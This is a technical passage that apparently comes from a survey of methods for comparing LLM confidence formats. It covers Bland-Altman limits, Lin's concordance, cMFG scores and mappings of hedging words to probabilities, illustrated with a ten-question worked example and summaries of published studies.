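Neither average shows how much the difference varies from one question to the next. In the 1980s the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a measure of this for comparing two ways of taking the same clinical measurement. Their *limits of agreement* are the mean signed difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall inside. The standard deviation here is 16.8 points, so the limits are

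$$15 \pm 1.96 \times 16.8, \text{ or } -18 \text{ to } 48$$

For a single answer, the stated confidence could plausibly be from 18 points below the sampling agreement to 48 points above it. Whether that range is acceptable depends on the use, and Bland and Altman left the decision to the people who need the measurement.

The limits also assume that the differences are about the same size across the scale. To check this, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of its two readings. In the example, the four questions whose readings average above 90 have differences between −10 and 5, and the other six have differences between 15 and 40, so a single interval describes neither group well. Stated confidence will often produce this pattern, because it tends to stay near the top of the scale while the other format's readings fall.

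### Concordance

Pearson's *r* between the two columns is 0.75, which looks like fairly good agreement. But *r* would stay at 0.75 if every stated number dropped by 40 points or shrank to half its size. Lawrence Lin's *concordance correlation coefficient*, from 1989, takes both kinds of change into account:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2} = \frac{2\times 94}{39+404+15^2} = 0.28$$

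Here *s*<sub>xy</sub> is the covariance of the two formats' readings, *s*<sub>x</sub>² and *s*<sub>y</sub>² are their variances, and the last term is the squared gap between their averages. The coefficient is 1 only if the two readings are identical on every question.

A shift between the formats enlarges the last term. A stretch, where one format's readings are more spread out than the other's, makes the variances unequal, so the denominator grows faster than the numerator. The example has both problems. Subtracting 15 from every stated number would remove the shift and raise the coefficient from 0.28 to 0.42. The remaining gap to 0.75 comes from the stretch, since the stated numbers have a standard deviation of 6 points and the sampling agreements have one of 20.

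### ECE between two formats

One can also compute an expected calibration error (ECE) using the second format's reading in place of accuracy. Average sampling agreement is 90 for the four answers with a stated confidence of 95, 73 for the three at 90, and 53 for the three at 80. Weighting the gaps of 5, 17 and 27 points by the number of answers gives 15 points, or an ECE of 0.15.

This version needs no correctness labels, so it doesn't measure calibration. If two formats both give 95 to every wrong answer, the ECE between them is zero.

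Differences in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, so the result is at most the mean absolute difference. It is at least the absolute value of the mean signed difference. The result also depends on which format defines the bins. Grouping the same ten answers by sampling agreement gives 0.18 instead of 0.15, so a paper that reports this measure should state which format it grouped by.

### Half the number, or the same number every time

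Two invented formats show which kinds of agreement score well on these measures. One halves each stated number, so 95 becomes 47.5. The other gives 74 for every question.

| Measure | Number and sampling agreement | Number and half the number | Constant 74 and sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.72 | 1 | undefined |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.75 | 1 | undefined |
| Mean signed difference | 15 | 44.5 | 0 |
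| Mean absolute difference | 18 | 44.5 | 18 |
| Limits of agreement | −18 to 48 | 38 to 51 | −42 to 42 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ECE between formats | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 |

Halving the second format's numbers preserves their order, yet the two formats' readings are then 44.5 points apart on average and their concordance is almost zero. Doubling the second format's numbers easily corrects this large disagreement, whereas no rescaling that keeps the order could correct a poor rank correlation.

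The constant format is more worrying because it contains no information about which answers are doubtful, yet its mean absolute difference from the sampling agreement is the same as that of the real stated numbers, and its mean signed difference and ECE are perfect. It does worse only on concordance and on the limits of agreement, which are wider.

If a model gives 74 to every question in both formats, every distance is zero and so are both limits of agreement. The rank correlation, Pearson's *r* and Lin's coefficient are all undefined. A small distance is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless the readings in each format also vary.

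Something similar happens in real data. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) gives each hedging phrase a number: the average sampling agreement of the sentences in which a model used it. It then measures how far that number is from the sampling agreement on new questions from the same data set. Of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average errors, 0.08 and 0.09. But their numbers also varied the least from phrase to phrase, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean, compared with 16% to 29% for the other models. Their phrases predicted sampling agreement closely but hardly distinguished one level of agreement from another.

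### Stated confidence and token scores in 30 models

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of correlation, distance and calibration on the same data. They tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, including judgments of grammar, paraphrase detection, causal reasoning and MMLU. They had each model give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, then divided the confidence by 10. The token score was the rescaled probability of the chosen option, as in Kumar and colleagues' study.

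Within each combination of model, task and prompt, the Pearson correlation across questions between the model's token scores and its stated confidence averaged 0.135. A model's token score for an answer is therefore almost no help in predicting the confidence it will state.

They also compared *base* models, trained only to predict text, with *instruction-tuned* versions, trained further to follow requests.

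| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Base | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between formats | 0.172 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Distance between formats | 0.271 | 0.241 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence against accuracy | 0.287 | 0.191 | below 0.001 |

Zhang and colleagues call the distance Euclidean but give no formula. For a single pair of readings, Euclidean distance is the absolute difference, so 0.271 probably means that the formats were about 27 points apart on a typical question.

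On these figures, instruction tuning makes the two formats agree slightly more on how they rank answers and slightly less on the confidence values themselves. Neither effect would be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. There is much stronger evidence that calibration error rises, meaning that stated confidence becomes less accurate as a probability. A researcher who looked only at the correlation could miss this and conclude that instruction tuning improves stated confidence.

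The wording of the prompt also shifted stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token score. On three models, praise before the question raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with the token score from 0.266 to 0.130. Criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised stated confidence and lowered the correlation. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer did not significantly change either one.

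The other two tasks, CoQA and TriviaQA, required free-form answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and computed *semantic entropy*, which is higher when the answers spread over more meanings. Entropy isn't on a probability scale, so its distance from stated confidence would be meaningless, and they report only the correlation between stated confidence and negated entropy. Across ten instruction-tuned LLaMA and Mistral models, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, where the questions belong to a conversation about a passage.

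### Why wider spread can raise both correlation and distance

Zhang and colleagues fitted regressions to 363 combinations of model, task and prompt to find out which properties are associated with agreement. The 28 predictors included model family and size, task, accuracy, and the average and standard deviation of each format's readings. The coefficients are standardised, so a beta of 0.5 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor is associated with a rise of half a standard deviation in the outcome, with the other predictors held fixed.

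A wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation between the formats (beta 0.194) but also with a greater distance between them (beta 0.780). In the original units, a standard deviation one point larger on the 0–10 scale went with a 0.04 higher correlation and a 0.08 greater distance.

The first result is what restricted range would lead one to expect. The second follows largely from arithmetic. The average squared difference between two formats breaks down as

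$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2 = (\bar x-\bar y)^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2r\,s_x s_y$$

For the ten questions, this is 225 + 39 + 404 − 188 = 480. Extra spread in *x* increases *s*<sub>x</sub>², and only the last term can offset the increase. When the correlation is weak, that term is small, so most of the extra spread adds to the distance. If the averages, the correlation and the spread of *y* stay fixed, the squared difference is smallest when *s*<sub>x</sub> equals *r* × *s*<sub>y</sub>. At a correlation of 0.135, stated confidence would be closest to the token score if its standard deviation were 13.5% of the token score's. Training a model to minimise this distance would therefore push it towards stating nearly the same confidence every time, unless the training also improved the correlation.

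Because of this arithmetic, the beta of 0.780 is poor evidence about how models produce confidence. It is still a useful warning for comparing models, since a model can have a smaller distance because its stated confidence varies less. Zhang and colleagues treat the coefficients as descriptive because many of the predictors overlap.

The relationship also doesn't hold in every comparison. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218 and the distance rose from 0.175 to 0.205, even though the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 14-billion-parameter base models dropped from 1.23 to 0.71. The regression holds the other predictors fixed, but several of them can change at once between two versions of a model.

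### Readings that ignore the answer

The confidence a format produces can vary from question to question without depending on the particular answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* introduces three measures to detect this, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Robustness* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across ten wordings of the prompt, averaged over questions and counting only replies that give the same answer. *Stability* uses one prompt and ten sampled answers. It is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence within the largest group of answers that share a meaning. *Sensitivity* measures whether the confidence changes when the meaning does. If *A*<sub>i</sub> is the largest group of equivalent answers to question *i*, *B*<sub>i</sub> is the smallest, and *D* is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the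 other, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(A_i,B_i)-D(A_i,A_i)\bigr|$$

The paper tests stability and sensitivity in a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Every question has a difficulty drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each answer is correct with probability 1 minus the difficulty. Four artificial predictors then assign confidence.

| Predictor | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
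|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether the answer is right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uses only the question's difficulty | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gives 1 or 0 at random, 1 more often on easy questions | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The second predictor gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Yet it is almost perfectly calibrated, separates right answers from wrong ones well across questions, and has a stability of 1.00. Only its sensitivity of 0.00 shows that its confidence doesn't depend on the answer. Two formats could agree closely for the same reason, if confidence in both depends on the difficulty of the question and not on the model's answer.

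Stated confidence in real models resembles this predictor. Averaged over 11 models, stated confidence had a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.03 on SciQ, a set of science questions. On PopQA, its stability was 0.98 and its sensitivity 0.07. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was almost as stable but more sensitive, with sensitivities of 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA.

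Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it counts any change in confidence, even one in the wrong direction. The random predictor scores 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ, even though its confidence is unrelated to which answer is right. Low sensitivity is good evidence that a format's confidence doesn't depend on the answer, but moderate sensitivity could come from noise.

### The cMFG score

Constant confidence is also a problem for studies of hedging, since many models rarely hedge. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tried to design a distance measure that such a model couldn't score well on.

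They compare two readings of each assertion in a reply. The first, *decisiveness*, is the probability that a reader would give the assertion judging only by its wording, as estimated by a language model. The second is a form of sampling agreement, the share of 20 new answers that don't contradict the assertion. The faithfulness of a reply *R* with assertions *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>m</sub> is 1 minus the mean absolute difference:

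$$f(R) = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_k)-\text{conf}(A_k)\bigr|$$

Like any distance, a plain average of *f* over all replies can give a high score to a model that never hedges. Such a model's decisiveness is always 1, so its average *f* equals its average sampling agreement. If its samples agree 80% of the time, it scores 0.8.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten bins by sampling agreement, average *f* within each bin, and give every bin equal weight. The result is the *conditional mean faithful generation* score, or cMFG:

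$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bar f_j$$

where the *j*-th term is the average of *f* in bin *j*. This approximates the score the model would get if its sampling agreement were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that never hedges now scores 0.5, however confident it is on average. In their tests, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and between 0.51 and 0.70 when asked to hedge.

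The correction works against constant certainty but not against constant hedging. If a model expresses every answer with the same decisiveness *c*, its expected score is

$$1-\int_0^1 |c-v|\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2}+c(1-c)$$

The score is 0.5 for a model that never hedges, 0.71 for one that makes everything sound 70% likely, and 0.75 for one that makes everything sound like an even chance. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the baseline for random decisiveness. This is correct if a coin toss picks between complete certainty and complete doubt, but decisiveness drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67. An uninformative strategy can therefore score above 0.5, up to 0.75.

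*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models and concludes that their expressed uncertainty follows their sampling agreement only weakly. But constant hedging could produce any score in that range, so the scores alone can't establish even a weak connection.

Fine-tuning has raised some models' scores above 0.75, the limit for constant hedging. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained three open models on their own answers, with hedges added to match the agreement among their sampled answers. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA with an ordinary prompt. Afterwards, two versions of OLMo 2 scored 0.79 and 0.78, and Tülu 3 scored 0.71.

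When a model's sampling agreement covers only part of the scale, some of the ten bins are empty or nearly empty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that if the empty bins count against a model, even one that hedges perfectly can score well below 1. Their revised score, cMFG*, uses bins with equal numbers of replies and weights each bin by its width on the confidence scale, so it covers only the range the model uses.

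This avoids empty bins but removes the fixed baseline. If a model's sampling agreement is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the model scores 0.8 on cMFG* by never hedging and 0.9 by making every answer sound 80% likely. A cMFG* score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the best constant level of confidence would score on the same replies.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, report cMFG* values of 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both prompted to hedge precisely. Two 8-billion-parameter models that they trained to state matching numerical confidence reached 0.83 and 0.84. A model that always stated the same confidence could also reach these values if sampling agreement varied little. Their plots of stated confidence against sampling agreement on PopQA are better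 evidence, because they show the trained models' confidence staying close to sampling agreement at both low and high levels.

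## Turning confidence words into numbers

We need a mapping function to turn the words in the ten-question example into numbers before we can compute a distance or an ECE. Two reasonable mappings can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose two researchers analyze the same replies from a model. The first maps "almost certain", "likely" and "about even" to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The words then differ from the model's stated numbers by 0.10 on average, and both formats have an ECE of 0.29. This researcher would report that the formats nearly agree and are both badly calibrated. The second maps the words to 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50, which raises the average difference to 0.23 and lowers the words' ECE to 0.14. This researcher would report that the formats disagree and that the words are better calibrated than the numbers.

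### What a mapping can change

A mapping *f* is strictly increasing if a stronger word always gets a higher number. For any two words *u* and *v*,

$$u \text{ is stronger than } v \iff f(u) > f(v)$$

Answers with the same word also get the same value, so ties are preserved. The mapping therefore can't change rho, tau, gamma or AUROC, which depend only on order and ties. Distance and ECE do change, and Pearson's *r* generally does too, because they use the values themselves.

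A mapping that gives two words the same number creates ties that were not in the model's replies. This can change all four measures, and so can a mapping that changes the order of the words. The mapping in the last row below gives "almost certain" and "likely" the same number.

| Almost certain | Likely | About even | Rho with the numbers | AUROC | Mean absolute difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
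| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.61 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.61 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.44 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The merged mapping has the lowest ECE of the three even though it discards a distinction in the model's answers, so a low ECE is a poor reason to prefer a mapping.

The proof requires a single mapping for all the questions. Ghosh and colleagues instead recalibrated their confidence signals separately for each combination of model and question set. This raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and a classifier's reading of the models' internal activations from 0.086 to 0.83, and they attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations. For example, if a model called every answer "likely", separate fits might give the word a value of 0.9 on an easy set and 0.3 on a hard one. Those values would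 then correlate with any other signal fitted the same way, even though the model's wording never varied.

### Values from surveys of people

One common approach is to ask people what the words mean. Tian and colleagues took their values from a social-media survey with 123 respondents. Eikema and colleagues needed to turn numbers into words, so they built a table of intervals from a meta-analysis of human interpretations. In the table, "likely" covers confidences above 0.55 and up to 0.70, and "very likely" covers those above 0.80 and up to 0.90.

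Official scales use different values. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the range for "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. A confidence of 85% is "likely" on all three scales but "very likely" in the table of Eikema and colleagues. A study that borrows one of these tables should name it and report how much the result changes with another.

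Assigning each confidence word a fixed value from a survey assumes that readers agree on what the word means. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to interpret these words consistently but that people differ widely, so "likely" might mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which readers even reversed the intended order of some terms. This matters even for rank correlation and AUROC, which use only the order of the values, because researchers usually assume that order.

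Another problem with free text is that an answer may contain several hedges. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) introduces a large lookup table of human-assigned values, with "impossible" at 0, "tossup" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99, and averages the values of all the hedges in an answer. This method is simple, but hedges do not always combine by averaging. If the software treats "definitely possible" as two hedges, the average will be well above what most people mean by "possible".

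A language model can also read the hedge in context and assign a score, which Wang and Zhang list among the common strategies. These scores need to be checked against human judgments. Eikema and colleagues annotated 100 answers by hand, using their source's word values, and compared the annotations with GPT-5's scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.92, so GPT-5 ordered the answers much as the annotators did. But their faithfulness measure, cMFG, uses distances, and a judge could score every answer 0.2 too high without lowering the Spearman correlation. The mean absolute difference between the judge's scores and the annotators' would have been a more relevant check.

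### A range instead of a point

Psychologists have long treated a probability word as covering a range. A *membership function* gives every probability a value from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) built such functions for seven expressions from the answers of 809 people, who gave a minimum, a best and a maximum estimate for each. Between a person's minimum *a*, best estimate *b* and maximum *c*, the function is a triangle:

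$$\mu(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x-a}{b-a} & a\le x\le b\\[2mm] \dfrac{c-x}{c-b} & b< x\le c\end{cases}$$

Membership is zero outside that range. For a reader who puts "likely" between 60% and 90% with a best estimate of 70%, both 65% and 80% have a membership of 0.5. Wintle and colleagues averaged all participants' triangles at intervals of five percentage points. They set the boundary between neighbouring expressions where the two average curves cross, since a number there fits both equally well. They also used a simpler method, counting how often participants gave each number as their best estimate.

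Several numbers can fit a word perfectly well, and their membership values needn't add up to 1, so membership is not probability. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead give each phrase a probability distribution over confidence levels. "Maybe", for example, could be a beta distribution centred on 0.5 that falls away on both sides. They argue that a single value misses both the range one speaker has in mind and the variation between people.

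To compute an ECE from distributions, they let each answer count partly in every bin. If the phrase on answer *n* puts a probability of *P*<sub>n</sub>(*I*<sub>m</sub>) in bin *I*<sub>m</sub>, and *y*<sub>n</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy in that bin is

$$\text{acc}(I_m)=\frac{\sum_n P_n(I_m)\,y_n}{\sum_n P_n(I_m)}$$

The same weighting applies to the share of answers in the bin and to their average confidence. If every phrase has a single value, the formula reduces to ordinary ECE.

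An ECE computed from distributions doesn't mean the same thing as an ordinary ECE, however. Suppose a model calls every answer "likely" and is right 70% of the time, and the distribution for "likely" is uniform from 0.5 to 0.9. Mapping the word to its mean of 0.7 gives an ECE of zero. Using the full distribution, accuracy is 70% in every bin while confidence runs from 0.5 to 0.9, so with narrow bins the ECE is 0.10. This error comes entirely from the word's vagueness, since the model's accuracy matches the word's mean. The two kinds of ECE therefore shouldn't be compared directly. When Wang and colleagues compared their recalibration method with older ones, they replaced each distribution with its mean.

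They also compared sources for the distributions, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three smaller models. Phrases and distributions that GPT-4o had proposed in advance gave better calibration than distributions from a human survey or new ones the model wrote for every answer. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o's values are closer to what the phrases mean when the models use them, since values can match the models' accuracy on these questions for other reasons.

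### The model's own translation

A more direct way to find out what a model means by "likely" is to ask it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked what probability each describes on a scale from 0 to 100. They repeated each request ten times per model and compared the averages with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of human readers.

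The models' average values put the expressions in the same order as people's did, and were very close to the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. People disagree unusually widely about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. For the remaining expressions, the models generally gave somewhat higher values than people did. This gap may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence was weak. The extra gap averaged 2.1 points (*p* ≈ 0.05) and was not significant when the models also had to explain their values.

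Human surveys would thus be a fair first approximation for many of these words. But how a researcher asks for the number can affect it. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's values more consistent, yet GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave "almost certain" a value of 1 because it estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur. Petridis and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement the model treated as true. A researcher who asks for the number alongside the model's answer may therefore partly measure confidence in the answer again. Asking about the word alone avoids this, but the word may have a different meaning in an actual answer.

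#### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues tested whether a model uses its words consistently, which agreement with human readers doesn't show. They drew a number, such as 43, and asked the model for a word or short phrase that describes it. In a separate query, they asked what number the phrase represents. The *round-trip error* is the absolute difference between the two numbers. They sampled 30 numbers for each model and ran each one five times, for 150 round trips per model.

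Part of the error is unavoidable when a model has few values to return. If it uses *k* values in the best possible way, they divide the scale into *k* equal intervals of width 100/*k*, and the model returns the midpoint of the interval that contains the original number. The average distance from the midpoint of an interval is a quarter of its width, so the lowest possible average error is

$$\text{floor}(k)=\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{100}{k}=\frac{25}{k}$$

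A vocabulary with only three values has an average error of at least 8.3 points, however consistently the model uses it. A model that ignores the input and always returns 50 has an expected error of 25. Guessing at random would give 33.3, but Petridis and colleagues reject this as a baseline because a constant reply has a lower error. They also randomly re-paired the returned numbers with the original ones 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an error as low as the observed one.

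| Model | Distinct values returned | Floor | Average error | Shuffle test, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 0.10 |

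More than half of GPT-5.4's error could come from the small set of values it returns. Claude Haiku 4.5 returns more values but has three times the error, so a limited set of values explains little of its error. GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B have almost the same error, but only GPT-5.4 nano's returned numbers are clearly related to the original ones. GPT-5.4 nano's choice of words was fairly stable, and Petridis and colleagues trace its failure to the step from word to number. Gemma4 8B had trouble with the earlier step, from number to word, and gave about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number.

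The baselines are only approximate. A constant reply has an expected error of 25 points, but with only 30 numbers drawn at random, the standard error is about 2.6 points. The four models that failed to beat 25 had errors between 26.3 and 27.7, so they may be no worse than a constant reply. The floor also falls as a model returns more distinct values, even if the extra values are only noise. The distance above the floor therefore combines noise, badly spaced values and real disagreement between the two directions.

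A good round trip helps rule out an unstable vocabulary as the explanation when a model's confidence differs across formats. Suppose a model with a typical error of about 5 points states 95 for one answer and calls the same answer "about even". The difference of roughly 45 points is too large for an unstable vocabulary to explain. A good round trip doesn't establish that the model's confidence in its answers is consistent across formats, because the test involves no answers.

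### The accuracy observed with each word

One can turn a confidence word into a number by measuring how often the model is right when it uses the word, rather than by asking anyone what the word means. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) calls this number *marker confidence*. For example, GPT-4o described 31 of its answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, as "fairly certain". Of those answers, 20 were right, so the phrase gets a value of 20/31, or 65%.

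In the ten-question example, this rule gives "almost certain" 0.75, "likely" 0.67 and "about even" 0.33. The ECE of the words is now exactly zero because each word's value is the accuracy of the answers that carry it. The ECE would also be zero if the model had picked its words at random, so this result is not evidence of calibration.

Mapping a confidence phrase to the accuracy of the answers it accompanies doesn't show what the model means by the phrase. If answers marked "almost certain" are right 75% of the time, the phrase gets a value of 0.75 whether the model means 95% and is overconfident or means 75% and is perfectly calibrated. The mapping therefore removes the error that calibration is supposed to measure. It also increases the average distance from the stated numbers to 0.29, because those numbers are still overconfident.

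Ghosh and colleagues found this circularity in their original mapping, which gave each of their five labels the accuracy of the answers with that label. Comparing those values with accuracy would have partly compared accuracy with itself, so they replaced the values with fixed probabilities that don't depend on correctness.

#### Fitting on some questions and testing on others

Fitting word values to correctness is legitimate for predicting accuracy, as long as the test questions are separate. Tian and colleagues divided their questions into five parts, fitted the word values on four, and measured ECE on the fifth, repeating this with each part held out in turn. Words that didn't occur in the fitting data kept their survey values. The table below gives GPT-4's results on three sets of questions. The last row shows the results with temperature scaling, a one-parameter adjustment also fitted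 to correctness.

| GPT-4's stated confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, survey values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Words, fitted values | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Numbers as stated | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Numbers, temperature-scaled | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.156 |

Fitting helped greatly on SciQ and TruthfulQA and not at all on TriviaQA, where the survey values already worked well. On TruthfulQA, the fitted words did better than the raw numbers by 0.268, but only the words had been fitted using correctness labels. When both formats were fitted, the difference was 0.074.

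Wang and colleagues report a starker case. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's numbers had an ECE of 0.52, while its phrases, mapped to their means, had an ECE of 0.22. After Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy, both had an ECE of 0.11. A researcher could report a difference of 0.30 when studying how the model expresses confidence, or no difference when studying how well a recalibrated system could use that confidence. Both questions are reasonable, but a fair comparison has to treat the two formats alike.

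A fitted mapping can also change the order of the confidence words. For Claude 1 on SciQ, the area under Tian and colleagues' accuracy-coverage curve was 0.664 with survey values and 0.623 with fitted values. That area depends on which answers a system withholds first, which would not change if the fit kept the words distinct and in the same order. The fit therefore probably swapped or merged some words in at least one rotation, though averaging over five smaller test sets may also have contributed to the difference.

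On very small data sets, held-out fitting can bias the results if we set each answer's value from the other answers with the same word. Leaving out Q4, which is right, lowers the value of "almost certain" to 2/3, whereas leaving out Q10, which is wrong, raises it to 1. Every right answer therefore gets a lower value than the wrong answers with the same word. On the ten questions, this procedure gives an ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than chance. A separate test set avoids the problem because all its questions share one mapping.

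Held-out fitting shows whether the accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence word is stable across samples of questions. However many questions are used, it can't show what probability the word stands for, because the accuracy can be just as stable when the model is overconfident as when it uses "likely" for a different probability than people do.

### The average internal confidence behind each word

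Liu and Cohan assign each hedge a value equal to the average sampling agreement of the answers it accompanies. They call this value *marker internal confidence*, and computing it requires no correctness labels. It allows for a model that uses words in an unusual but consistent way. If "perhaps" always accompanies answers on which the samples agree, its value will be high, whatever human readers think it means.

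The ten questions show a problem with that freedom. Average sampling agreement is 0.68 for "almost certain", 0.77 for "likely" and 0.80 for "about even". Using these averages as the words' values reverses the order of the words, which changes their rank correlation with the stated numbers from −0.61 to 0.61 and lowers their AUROC from 0.69 to 0.31. The formats now appear to agree rather than conflict because the mapping makes "about even" the most confident expression. Three or four answers per word are too few to trust this reversal, but if it appeared in a larger sample, a researcher would have to decide whether the model uses the words with different meanings or fails to use them properly.

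If a study fits the words' numerical values to sampling agreement and then compares those values with sampling agreement, the comparison is also circular, because the average gap on the fitting data is zero by construction. Liu and Cohan therefore measured the error on new questions.

### Do words keep their values across data sets?

A mapping is most useful if it transfers to questions it wasn't fitted on. Liu and Cohan tested this with their 13 models on 11 data sets. On new questions from the same data set, the average error of the hedges' values was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On different data sets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

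The order of the hedges seemed more stable than their values. Liu and Cohan ranked the hedges by internal confidence within each data set, then computed Spearman correlations between pairs of data sets, using the hedges found in both. The average correlation was 0.68 or higher for most models. But the rankings included the absence of a hedge as an entry, and leaving it out changed the result considerably.

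| Model | With "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A little arithmetic shows how much one marker can do. Suppose two data sets share *n* markers, "no hedge" ranks first in both, and the others fall in random order. The expected Spearman correlation is then

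$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

This is 0.75 for three markers and 0.5 for five, even though the actual hedges have no consistent order. Qwen3-32B reliably distinguishes hedging from not hedging, but the evidence that it orders its hedges consistently is weak. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, and its high correlation can't come from the unhedged answers.

Liu and colleagues found even less stability when they ranked markers by accuracy instead. Across seven models and seven data sets, the average rank correlation was 0.21, with a maximum of 0.37 for Qwen2.5-32B. They included only expressions that appear in the answers, so there is no "no hedge" category to raise the figure.

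Noise could explain part of this, because the analysis included markers with as few as ten uses. An accuracy of 70% estimated from ten answers has a standard error of 14 points, about as large as the typical spread between markers. Raising the minimum to 50 and then 100 uses hardly changed the average rank correlation, which was 0.23 and 0.21 respectively. With 100 uses the standard error is below 5 points, so noise in the accuracies probably isn't the main reason for the low correlations. But the spread between markers shrank from 20% of the mean to 12%, which suggests that some of the original differences were noise.

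The same study also compared the transferred values with plain numerical confidence. When marker values were fitted and tested on the same data set, their average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.17 for stated numbers. This advantage came from the fitting. When Liu and colleagues applied the values to other data sets, their ECE rose to 0.18, and stated numbers did better for six of the seven models.

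Much of the instability tracks question difficulty. The accuracy of answers with a given marker correlated with the model's overall accuracy on the data set, at 0.76 on average. We would expect this if "probably" carried little information about individual answers, since answers with that word would then be right about as often as the others. Refitting the mapping for each data set corrects the values but gives the same word different values in different data sets. Pooling the results would then bring back the false correlation in Ghosh and colleagues' data.

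### Measures that need no mapping

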